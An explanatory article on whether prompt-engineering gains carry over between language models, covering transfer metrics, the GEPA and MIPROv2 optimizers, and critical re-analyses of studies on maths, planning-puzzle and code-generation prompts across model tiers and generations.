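# Do prompt-engineering gains transfer between language models?

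## How a prompt's gain and its transfer are measured

A large language model takes in text and continues it. The prompt is the text that a person or program supplies, and it may include an instruction, worked examples, a required output format and the question itself. Its wording can greatly change how well the model does, so people have developed the craft of writing prompts, known as prompt engineering, and more recently software that searches for good prompts automatically. They usually test the prompts on one model or a few. New models arrive every few months, and prompts often stay in use after the model has changed.

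*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a firm switches from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the stronger o3 but keeps the prompt it tuned for GPT-4o. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, o3 solves 92.27% with the old prompt and 98.37% with a prompt tuned for o3, a difference of about six points. Whether the old prompt still helps at all depends on what o3 scores with a plain, untuned prompt. If that score were, say, 88%, the old prompt would still be useful, but if it were 95%, the firm would do better to delete it.

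GPT-4o is the source model here, on which the firm tuned its prompt, and o3 is the target model, to which the prompt moves. Both are executor models, which carry out the task. Automatic tuning usually also uses a reflector model, which reads the executor's failures and proposes new wording. The reflector can be the same model as the executor or a much more expensive one. Researchers who write that they tuned a prompt "on" a model normally mean the executor, even though the reflector wrote the words.

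### Four meanings of "tier"

People who move prompts between models often say that a prompt went "up" or "down" a tier. "Tier" can mean a model's price, size, generation or measured ability, and these rankings don't always match.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, rank models by price and state explicitly that this is not a ranking by ability. In 17 of their 75 comparisons between neighbouring price tiers, the more expensive model scored lower. For instance, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four of their tasks. Even the price order of that pair is unclear, because vendors charge different rates for input and output tokens (fragments of words). In the price list they used, 3.5 Flash costs more than 2.5 Pro per million input tokens ($1.50 against $1.25) but less per million output tokens ($9 against $10).

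A model with a low rate per token can also be expensive per answer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor at $0.20 per million output tokens, one of the lowest rates in their study. The model wrote 8,227 tokens per chess position on average, so a thousand calls cost $1.68. A thousand calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered in 12 tokens, cost $0.71. Studies also report different rates for the same model. Lesort and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Oved and colleagues list it at $1 and $6.

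Models can be ranked from weaker to stronger by size, generation or measured ability. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Older research usually ranked models this way, and it still works for open models, but vendors of closed models seldom publish the number. Generation is easy to look up, but a small new model may be better or worse than a large old one. Measured ability is closest to what most people mean by "stronger", but it applies only to the task and prompt used to measure it, which is a problem when studying the effect of prompts.

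### How a program tunes a prompt

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for a better-scoring prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The search generates candidate prompts and evaluates them. Evaluation takes most of the computing because the executor must run each serious candidate on many examples. Much of the recent work on transfer uses two optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the optimizer of that name, which is short for Genetic-Pareto. It starts from a simple seed prompt and splits the available examples in two, one part for learning from mistakes and one for selection. Then it repeats this loop:

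1. **Pick a prompt from the pool.** For every selection example, GEPA notes which prompts have the best score so far. It keeps those that lead on at least one example and drops any that another prompt matches or beats throughout. It draws one of the survivors at random, so that a prompt leading on 30 examples is three times as likely to come up as a prompt leading on 10.
2. **Run it.** The executor works through three learning examples under that prompt while GEPA records its reasoning, tool calls and answers. A feedback function returns a score and, where possible, an explanation in words, such as a compiler error or the documents that a search missed.
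3. **Rewrite it.** The reflector receives the prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a new version. Its standing instructions ask it to include facts peculiar to the task and any general strategy that worked.
4. **Test the new version.** The executor tries the same three examples again. If the score does not rise, GEPA throws the new version away. If it rises, the new version joins the pool and the executor runs it on the whole selection part.

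After GEPA has used all its allowed runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection part. The researchers then score that prompt on test questions that were not used in the search.

GEPA's rule in step 1 keeps a prompt that is mediocre on average if it solves something no other prompt solves. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always rewriting the current best prompt, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GEPA's rule gained 12.44 points on average, while always rewriting the best prompt gained 6.05.

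In one of their runs, on GPT-4.1 Mini, the reflector revised a prompt for rewriting a user's private query so that an outside model can help without learning who the user is. The seed prompt contains little more than that instruction and scores 82.26. An early revision, about a page long, adds instructions for the executor to replace names, dates, places and links with neutral terms and to explain its choices, and scores 90.99. A later version adds an instruction to mark character profiles as fictional (94.44), and another adds a warning against lightly obscuring a name that should be removed entirely (94.67). Most of these additions are information about the task, which any executor could use. But some presumably correct habits specific to GPT-4.1 Mini, and these may not help a model without those habits.

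MIPROv2 writes all its candidates before comparing them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier version, MIPRO. MIPROv2 first collects demonstrations, which are worked examples to place in the prompt, by running a model on training inputs and saving each step's inputs and outputs whenever the final answer scores well. A proposer model then drafts instructions using summaries of the data and the program, along with some of the saved demonstrations. The proposer has the same role as GEPA's reflector, but it works mainly from successful runs.

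MIPROv2 then chooses a combination of instructions and demonstrations. In the setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt. A program with one model call therefore has 18 × 18 = 324 possible combinations, and a program with two calls has 324 × 324 = 104,976, far too many to try. MIPROv2 searches them with Bayesian optimization. It keeps a statistical estimate of how much each choice contributes to the score, with all choices equal at the start. It tries a combination on a small batch of examples, updates the estimate, and then favours choices that have appeared in high-scoring combinations. Periodically, it runs a full evaluation of the combination with the best average so far, and it returns the best of the fully evaluated combinations. The search cannot write new instructions, so its result can be no better than the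 best combination of the instructions and demonstrations it prepared.

Demonstrations can matter more than instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested prompts on Llama-3-8B, which scored 26.8% with the plain prompt on a task of diagnosing heart disease from patient data. It scored 25.8% with optimized instructions alone and 79.2% with optimized demonstrations alone. Parts of a prompt can also come from different models. In this study, GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions, and GPT-4o supplied the demonstrations for two harder tasks. The experiments kept the models that ran the prompts and proposed the instructions fixed, which the researchers list as a limitation because the method might behave differently with other models.

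### Native gain, transferred gain and transfer gap

Write S(B, *p*) for the score of model B under prompt *p* on some fixed task. The baseline prompt is the untuned one from which everybody starts. For a source model A and a target model B, three differences matter:

- **native gain of B** = S(B, prompt tuned on B) − S(B, baseline prompt)
- **transferred gain from A to B** = S(B, prompt tuned on A) − S(B, baseline prompt)
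- **transfer gap from A to B** = S(B, prompt tuned on A) − S(B, prompt tuned on B)

All three measures use the target model's score, not the source model's score under its own prompt. The transferred gain equals the target's native gain plus the transfer gap, so any two of these give the third.

In an invented example, a weak model scores 40 out of 100 with the baseline prompt, 52 with its own tuned prompt and 38 with the strong model's tuned prompt. The strong model scores 80 with the baseline prompt, 84 with its own tuned prompt and 81 with the weak model's. A transfer matrix shows these scores with source models as rows and target models as columns. In this example, an extra row holds the baseline scores.

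| Prompt tuned on | Weak model's score | Strong model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 40 | 80 |
| Weak model | 52 | 81 |
| Strong model | 38 | 84 |

Reading down the columns gives the differences:

| Target | Native gain | Transferred gain | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, given the weak model's prompt | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Weak model, given the strong model's prompt | +12 | −2 | −14 |

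In the invented example, the weak model's prompt improves the strong model's score by one point over no tuning, but falls three points short of a prompt tuned on the strong model. The +1 matters to someone who cannot tune on the strong model, while the −3 is what someone who can would lose by reusing the weak model's prompt. Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. The prompts they moved from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini beat the baseline on average but not GPT-4.1 Mini's own GEPA prompts. In the other direction, the invented example's strong-model prompt is worse for the weak model than no tuning at all.

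Researchers measure transfer against different reference points. Lesort and colleagues report the transferred gain, which is the change from each target model's baseline. Wang and colleagues define transfer by the gap between the transferred prompt's score and that of the target's own best prompt. The same runs could give mostly positive values by the first measure and mostly negative values by the second, so it is worth checking which one each paper uses before concluding that two papers contradict each other.

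Wang and colleagues define the transfer gap against the prompt that maximizes the target's score, so by definition the gap can never be above zero. In practice, nobody can search every possible string, so the borrowed prompt is compared with the best prompt an optimizer found, and the borrowed one can score higher. Oved and colleagues allow for this in their "target regret", which is the transfer gap with its sign reversed. A negative regret means that searching on the source found a better prompt for the target than searching on the target did. A positive transfer gap may therefore reflect a poor search on the target as much as a good prompt from the source.

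### Interaction, headroom and the choice of scale

The weak model's prompt raises the weak model's score by 12 points and the strong model's by 1. This difference in a prompt's effect between models is called an interaction, and here it is 12 − 1 = 11 points. The strong model's prompt shows a different kind of interaction, adding 4 points on one model and subtracting 2 on the other. This change of sign is the more serious finding. Averaging the two effects would hide it, giving a gain of 1 point that matches neither model's result.

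Differences in size are harder to interpret, because the two models start from different places. The weak model gets 60 questions in 100 wrong at baseline and the strong model only 20. Measured in percentage points, the weak model's native gain is three times the strong model's, 12 against 4. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the two are equal:

| | Gain in points | Errors at baseline | Share of errors removed |
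|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, own prompt | +12 | 60 | 20% |
| Strong model, own prompt | +4 | 20 | 20% |
| Strong model, weak model's prompt | +1 | 20 | 5% |
| Weak model, strong model's prompt | −2 | 60 | −3.3% (more errors) |

In these numbers, tuning helps the weak model more if gains are measured in percentage points, but not if they are measured as the share of errors removed. Which measure is better depends on the use. Points count the extra questions answered correctly, which is what matters if each correct answer has a fixed value. The share of errors removed is more informative when mistakes are serious, since going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves them. A prompt that lowers accuracy shows a loss on either measure. On either measure, too, the weak model's prompt helps much more on the model it was tuned for (20% of errors removed) than on the other model (5%).

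Headroom is how much a better prompt could still raise a given model's score on a given task. Weak models can have little headroom too, even when their scores are far below 100. On LiveBench-Math, a set of competition mathematics problems, Oved and colleagues found that the untuned prompt gave GPT-4.1 Nano 41.5, GPT-4.1 Mini 58.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna 72.1, and that every optimized prompt came within one to four points of those scores. Rewording the prompt barely helped even GPT-4.1 Nano, which was getting more than half the problems wrong. A better prompt can fix errors caused by a misunderstood format or an unstated rule, but mostly can't fix those caused by an inability to do the mathematics.

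Headroom can't be observed directly either. In the invented example, the strong model has at least 4 points of headroom because one prompt raises its score by 4, but the search may have missed a better prompt. So when a prompt adds nothing on a strong model, it may be the wrong prompt for that model, or the model may have nothing to gain from any prompt. Only the strong model's native gain helps to distinguish these explanations.

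### Early results

Researchers were moving prompts between models by 2019. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a model that fills in missing words, by giving it factual sentences with a gap, such as one after "was born in". The benchmark had one handwritten sentence pattern for each of 41 kinds of fact. They collected up to 40 alternatives for each kind from Wikipedia and by paraphrasing, and some made a large difference to accuracy. For people's religions, "who converted to" was 60 points more accurate than "is affiliated with the … religion".

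They then learned, for each model, how much weight to give each phrasing, and swapped the weights between models. BERT came in a base and a large size, and ERNIE was a model of about the same size as BERT-base with added knowledge about named entities. For the pool that combined the Wikipedia phrasings with the handwritten one, their accuracies (in per cent) work out like this:

| Source → target | Handwritten prompt | Source's weights | Target's own weights | Transferred gain | Transfer gap |
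|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large → BERT-base | 31.1 | 40.1 | 39.6 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
| BERT-base → BERT-large | 32.3 | 42.2 | 43.9 | +9.9 | −1.7 |
| ERNIE → BERT-base | 31.1 | 39.5 | 39.6 | +8.4 | −0.1 |
| BERT-base → ERNIE | 32.1 | 40.5 | 43.8 | +8.4 | −3.3 |

Most of the gain remained in every transfer, and BERT-base did slightly better with weights learned on BERT-large than with its own. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because all the models used the same pool of ordinary English phrasings, and only the choice among them could be specific to a model. A modern optimizer that writes pages of instructions based on one model's mistakes can produce prompts that fail on another model in many more ways.

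Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared a baseline prompt, which contained example questions with bare answers, with one that also showed the reasoning between question and answer. They wrote eight such worked examples by hand and used them on most of their arithmetic benchmarks, across models from a few hundred million to 540 billion parameters, though they had to presume the sizes of OpenAI's models. There was no source model, because they had not tuned the examples on any of the models. They tested only whether one technique helped everywhere.

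Prompting with worked reasoning improved scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when prompted with answers alone, so the effect changed from negative to positive as model size increased. The effect also depended on the task. The technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but on problems that need a single step it improved scores very little or lowered them.

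*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls a prompting technique emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting fits this definition, so researchers who tested it only on small models would have rejected it, and those who tested it only on the largest would have recommended it to everyone.

The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to the models of that time. Three years later, Agrawal and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with a chain-of-thought program on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, and it solved 27% of the problems before any tuning. They did not run it without the reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure how much the reasoning helped. But a model of that size was plainly no longer writing nonsense between question and answer, and a 2022 rule based on parameter count would have misjudged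 it.

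## A rule-based maths prompt on three OpenAI models

Wei and colleagues found that including worked reasoning in the prompt helped only the largest models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reported nearly the opposite for a different prompt. Strict rules for solving maths problems gave the best scores on two weaker OpenAI models, but on GPT-5 they did worse than a simple request to think step by step. Khan called this the "Prompting Inversion" and concluded that stronger models need simpler prompts. If that held generally, firms could delete much of their old prompt text whenever they upgraded to a stronger model.

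### The prompts and the scores

Khan used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Wei and colleagues had also used. Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic and has a single number as its answer. One asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week (the answer is 540 metres).

The baseline prompt was the question alone. The second prompt also asked the model to think step by step, give its reasoning first and then state the answer clearly. The third, which Khan named Sculpting, told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set four rules. The model had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid any outside common sense or world knowledge, show all its arithmetic, and write "Final Answer:" before the result. The prompt illustrated the second rule with cookies, which the model was to treat only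 as countable, not as edible. Khan wrote these rules without an optimizer, after looking at the mistakes of less capable models in preliminary runs, so those models were in effect the source models.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are from the same generation but differ in size and price, while GPT-5 is from a later one. Khan ran all three on the same 100 problems. After the surprising result on GPT-5, he ran that model alone on 1,317 of the 1,319 problems in the test set.

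| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan describes Sculpting as detrimental on GPT-5, but it did worse only than the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with Sculpting, the same number as with the bare question, and 31 more with the step-by-step prompt, which is also shorter. A firm that kept the Sculpting prompt after upgrading would therefore have done as well as with no prompt, but worse than if it had switched to the step-by-step one.

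The step-by-step prompt removed a similar share of errors on each model: 5 of 14 on GPT-4o-mini (36%), 5 of 12 on GPT-4o (42%) and, on the full test, 31 of 79 on GPT-5 (39%). It added only about 2 points on GPT-5, instead of 5, because GPT-5 had a lower error rate to begin with. Sculpting's rules removed half the errors on GPT-4o-mini, three quarters on GPT-4o and none on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 still had some room to improve on this test.

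### Why the same rules might help one model and hinder another

Khan's best example of the rules helping is a problem about party bags. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the people she invites won't come. She invites 16 friends and bags cost $2 each, so she needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, which cost $24. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice. It worked out that 12 guests would come, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got 9 bags, or $18. With Sculpting, it took "per invited guest" literally and got the correct answer of $24.

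Khan blames the same literalness for new mistakes by GPT-5. In one problem, Suzy's iPhone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is four times as old as Ben's. Most people take this to mean Ben's phone is 2 years old and Brandon's is 8, and GPT-5 did too with the step-by-step prompt. With Sculpting, it read "two times older" as older by twice Suzy's age, which makes Ben's phone 1 + 2 = 3 years old and Brandon's 12. In another problem, a lemonade seller charges $2 a cup on Monday and "the same price" on Tuesday. With Sculpting, GPT-5 replied that it couldn't tell whether "the same price" meant the price of a cup or Monday's total takings.

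Khan proposes from such cases that the rules are a "guardrail" for GPT-4o but become "handcuffs" for GPT-5. In this account, GPT-4o often applies common sense where it doesn't belong, so forbidding it prevents more errors than it causes. GPT-5 mostly uses common sense appropriately, so the same ban removes something that was working. This mechanism is plausible and could apply to any prompt that corrects a particular model's recurring error.

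Khan describes four problems to show how Sculpting helped GPT-4o, but they support this less well than they seem to. On two of them, about James's sprints and a traffic jam, both prompts led to the right answer. A third problem is to find the next number in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, given the rule that each term is the previous term plus its position. Khan marks 18 as right and the step-by-step answer of 17 as wrong. But the listed numbers rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next should be 17, and the stated rule doesn't fit them. Khan also labels this problem as number 42 in the test set, but under the numbering that fits his labels for the sprint, iPhone and gift-bag problems, number 42 is about slices of apple pie.

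The remaining example, the gift-bag problem, is only loosely linked to the rules. The quarter of guests who stay away is given in the problem, so none of the four rules forbids the mistake of using it twice. Khan also changed the role, the two bans and the answer format together without testing them separately, so the ban on common sense may not have caused the difference on either model.

### How firm the reversal is

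On GPT-4o, the scores of 97 and 93 differ by four problems. The model answered the same problems under both prompts, so only problems solved under one prompt but not the other help distinguish the prompts. If the prompts were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either one. Suppose there were only four such problems and all were solved under Sculpting. The exact paired test then gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so two equally good prompts would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight.

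The true split may be less favourable to Sculpting. Khan's breakdown of the errors shows that GPT-4o made one over-literal reading error and one over-constraint error under Sculpting, and neither kind under the step-by-step prompt. If GPT-4o solved both of those problems with the step-by-step prompt, the split was 6 to 2 and p is about 0.29.

The GPT-5 result is much firmer. The difference is 31 problems in 1,317, or about 2.4 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference) of about 0.83 points, so the difference is about 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). Khan doesn't report which problems failed under both prompts, but even if none did, which is the worst case for the comparison, the difference would still be more than 2.7 standard errors.

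Testing the inversion requires comparing Sculpting's advantage over the step-by-step prompt on the two models. That advantage was +4.0 points on GPT-4o and −2.4 on GPT-5, a difference (interaction) of about 6.4 points. The standard errors are about 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.83 for GPT-5, or 3.2 combined, so the interaction is about 2.0 standard errors from zero, with p close to 0.05. On the 100 problems that both models answered, the interaction is 6 points, only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the GPT-4o result, and running that model on the other 1,217 problems would have removed most of it.

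So GPT-5 fairly clearly did better with the step-by-step prompt than with Sculpting, but it is unclear whether GPT-4o did better with Sculpting. Khan also suggests that the benefit of rules rises from weak models to middling ones and then falls. But the advantage grew only from two problems on GPT-4o-mini to four on GPT-4o, which is far too small a difference to show a rise.

The evidence is stronger that Sculpting's gain over the bare question disappeared. The gain was 9 problems on GPT-4o and zero on GPT-5. Even with the least favourable overlap between the failures, an exact test of the GPT-4o gain gives p of about 0.035. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, however. Khan's program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the Sculpting prompt requested, then for a boxed answer, and otherwise took the last number in the reply, which in "160 minutes (2 hours and 40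 minutes)" is 40. Khan reports that the program could parse more than 99% of replies, so this probably explains little of the gain, though one misread reply does matter when two prompts differ by only four problems.

The test set itself contains errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 300 GSM8K questions and removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, a larger share than the error rates developers reported for leading models. *KisMATH* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 2%, from 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers in a sample of 1,000. GPT-5 failed between 3.6% and 6% of the problems in Khan's full run, so flawed questions could account for a large part of its failures. A model gets an ambiguous question right by guessing what the writer meant, so a prompt that forbids common sense would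 make it do badly on such questions even if the prompt didn't make it worse at mathematics.

It is also uncertain which model Khan tested. The paper gives its version as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025), in *GPT-5 prompting guide*, presented GPT-5 as OpenAI's newest flagship ten months later, on 7 August 2025. Khan reports a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the likeliest next token. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, ran all their models at 1.0 because the GPT-5 models accept no other value. At 1.0 the same question can get a different answer each time, and Khan asked each question only once. Repeating the test on a clearly identified GPT-5, with several runs per problem, would be more useful than analysing these numbers further. So would testing another company's models, since all three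 of Khan's come from OpenAI.

### A planning puzzle with the opposite pattern

Schepanowski and Ling found that detailed prompts helped only the strongest model in their study. They used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. The models had to write out the whole sequence of moves without running any code. Each model attempted 50 puzzles, once under each of three prompts.

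The plain prompt gave the rules, the goal and the answer format. A chain-of-thought prompt added three solved examples that showed the board after every move. The third prompt, Algorithm-of-Thought, used the same three examples, but solved with a simple search procedure guided by how many squares each tile is from its proper place.

GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, 22% with chain of thought and 30% with the search procedure. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the plain prompt but did worse with both longer prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the plain prompt and none with the others, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none with any prompt. This ranking is based on measured ability on this task. Few people would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro below GPT-5-mini by size or price.

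The improvement on GPT-5-Thinking, from about 4 puzzles to 15, is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact paired test gives p between 0.001 and 0.02, depending on how the solved puzzles overlap. The harm to the weaker models is much less certain. GPT-5-mini solved at least one puzzle under every prompt, so it lost at most three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost its only one. However, GPT-5-mini gave up or asked for clarification far more often with the longer prompts, which suggests a real effect.

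This is the reverse of Khan's result, and there are several possible reasons. Schepanowski and Ling's prompts supplied a method, while Khan's mainly forbade things. GPT-5-Thinking was failing 92% of the puzzles, so there was much more room for a better prompt to help than on GSM8K. A model may also need a certain level of ability to carry out a search procedure. Neither study can separate these explanations, but the puzzle results show that a stronger model doesn't always do better with a simpler prompt.

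### Do stronger models need simpler prompts?

As a rule of thumb, Khan recommends constrained prompts for models that score below 90% on a validation set, the step-by-step prompt for those above 95%, and trying both in between. Three models can't establish such thresholds, especially when two of them were only two points apart at baseline. "Simpler" can also mean several different changes to a prompt, and the evidence is different for each.

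The case is strongest for dropping the request to think step by step. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, and these "reasoning models" do so without being asked. Vendrow and colleagues left the request out for such models, and noted that OpenAI's own guide for o1 advised this. Measured effects are less tidy. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on a small set of clinical reasoning problems:

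| Model | Type | Change in accuracy with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | standard | +7.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 | standard | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o | standard | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | reasoning | 0 |
| o3 | reasoning | −0.5 |

The standard models gained 4.5 points on average and the reasoning models gained 1.5, but DeepSeek R1 gained more than GPT-4o. The test had only 40 problems, which is too few to be confident in any of these differences.

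Asking the same model to reason first can also help on one test and hurt on another. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), it lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.02% to 27.38% on the main test but raised it from 12.80% to 36.29% on a second test, built by other researchers. GPT-5 did better on the main test with a larger thinking budget, although each increase helped less than the last. A strong model may therefore still benefit from more reasoning, but the user now asks for it through a setting instead of the prompt.

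Strict rules can lower scores too, though perhaps not only on strong models. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested five prompts on nine models. When the models were given examples and worked from their own earlier messages, the three lightest prompts scored about 0.24 on a measure of overlap with a reference text, a stricter one scored 0.22, and the strictest scored 0.16. Under the strictest prompt, the models committed to an answer less readily, rather like GPT-5 with the lemonade problem. Most of this drop disappeared when the models worked from the reference version of the earlier messages. The scores are averages over all nine models, so they don't show whether the drop was larger for the stronger ones.

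Detailed instructions about the task or the user's wishes remain useful even with a very capable model, because it can't infer them, and Agrawal and colleagues' prompts still helped when moved to a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* tells users to be more prescriptive about how readily the model should gather information. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for its current models, offers whole paragraphs of instructions on writing style, when to stop and ask, and when to add tests to code. It also advises users moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because that model is already more concise than its predecessors.

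## Standard prompting techniques for code on older and newer models

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested standard prompting techniques for writing code on three older models and their successors. They concluded that the techniques "age" differently in each model family: OpenAI's newer model gains less from them than its predecessor, Alibaba's newer Qwen model gains more, and Mistral's results are mixed.

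### The original study and the replication

Their study partly replicates one by Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. Khojah and colleagues took 221 Python functions from open-source projects and had GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model write each one from a short description, such as "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format". They tested all 32 combinations of five optional additions to the description: two examples of inputs and outputs, a request to reason step by step, a software-developer persona, the function's signature (its name and parameters) and a list of available packages.

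The function signature and the examples helped most. GPT-4o passed the tests 47.1% of the time with the step-by-step request alone and 57.5% with the signature and examples together. The examples made no significant difference on Mistral, and the other three additions made no significant difference on any model. Khojah and colleagues also tested the older GPT-3.5 and Llama2 and found broadly the same effects, so there was little sign that the original study's findings were out of date.

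Rudyk and colleagues dropped the signature, persona and package list, added two techniques from research on reasoning, and tested each technique separately. They used five prompts:

- **Zero-shot**, the baseline prompt, gives the description and asks for a Python function in one code block.
- **Few-shot** adds two examples of what the function should return for a given input.
- **Chain of thought** adds a request to think carefully and explain the answer step by step.
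- **Contrastive chain of thought** adds the same request, two correct examples and two wrong explanations.
- **Adapted program of thought** adds the step-by-step request and tells the model to express all its reasoning in code.

The wrong explanations follow a method from *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023). A program shuffles the numbers, names and other key items in a correct explanation, so the text still reads like reasoning but no longer makes sense.

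Rudyk and colleagues removed three faulty tasks, then ran the remaining 218 functions with five prompts on six models, three times each, for a total of 19,620 replies. They dropped another 23 functions because at least one reply for each contained no usable code, leaving 195.

Both studies score the code with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. The usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, then

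pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all fail. With three attempts and one success, pass@1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, pass@2 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and pass@3 is 1. Pass@1 is therefore just the average pass rate over the three runs.

### Which gains shrank and which lasted

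The table shows how many of the 195 functions each model got right with the baseline prompt, averaged over the three runs, and how many more or fewer it got right with each technique. A difference of one function is about half a percentage point.

| Model | Baseline | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Contrastive | Program of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
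| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

In the GPT pair, only the few-shot gain shrank. The contrastive gain persisted, and chain of thought and program of thought had already lowered scores on GPT-3.5. The few-shot gain fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2. As a share of the baseline score, it fell from 10.2% to 2.8%, which Rudyk and colleagues report as a change of −7.4.

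Gains turned clearly negative only in the Mistral pair. Chain of thought went from 6.7 extra functions to 3 fewer, and program of thought went from 5.3 extra to 3.3 fewer. But Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about 7 billion, so the two models differ in size as well as age. The prompts also differed slightly, because Mistral-7B needed special markers around its instructions. The few-shot and contrastive gains grew.

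The Qwen pair is the cleanest test of a generation change because both models have about 7 billion parameters. None of the four techniques worked less well on the newer model. Few-shot and contrastive prompts hurt Qwen2 and helped Qwen2.5. Rudyk and colleagues write that Qwen models "continue to benefit" from prompting, but Qwen2 had hardly benefited from any of the techniques. The +7.9 they report for few-shot prompting on Qwen comes mostly from the prompts no longer hurting performance.

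These differences are small, and the study reports no significance tests. Suppose the few-shot examples fixed 14 functions and broke 6 on GPT-3.5, and fixed 9 and broke 7 on GPT-4o. The gains would be 8 and 2 functions, close to the real ones, but the difference of 6 between them would have a standard error of about 6.

The original study gives a more direct reason for doubt. On the same 195 functions, with the same model name, technique and temperature, Khojah and colleagues found that few-shot examples raised GPT-4o from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 1.2 points in the replication. The few-shot gain on GPT-4o therefore differs by 2.7 points between the two studies, nearly as much as the 3.1-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o within the replication. If the original figure is right, few-shot examples help GPT-4o almost as much as they help GPT-3.5. GPT-4o also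 scored several points lower in the replication under every prompt the studies share, and Rudyk and colleagues don't establish why.

### Have newer models absorbed the techniques?

Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have increasingly "internalized" what prompting techniques used to supply. If a model has learned from worked solutions to reason step by step, telling it to do so adds nothing and may interfere with a learned method that works better than the prompted one.

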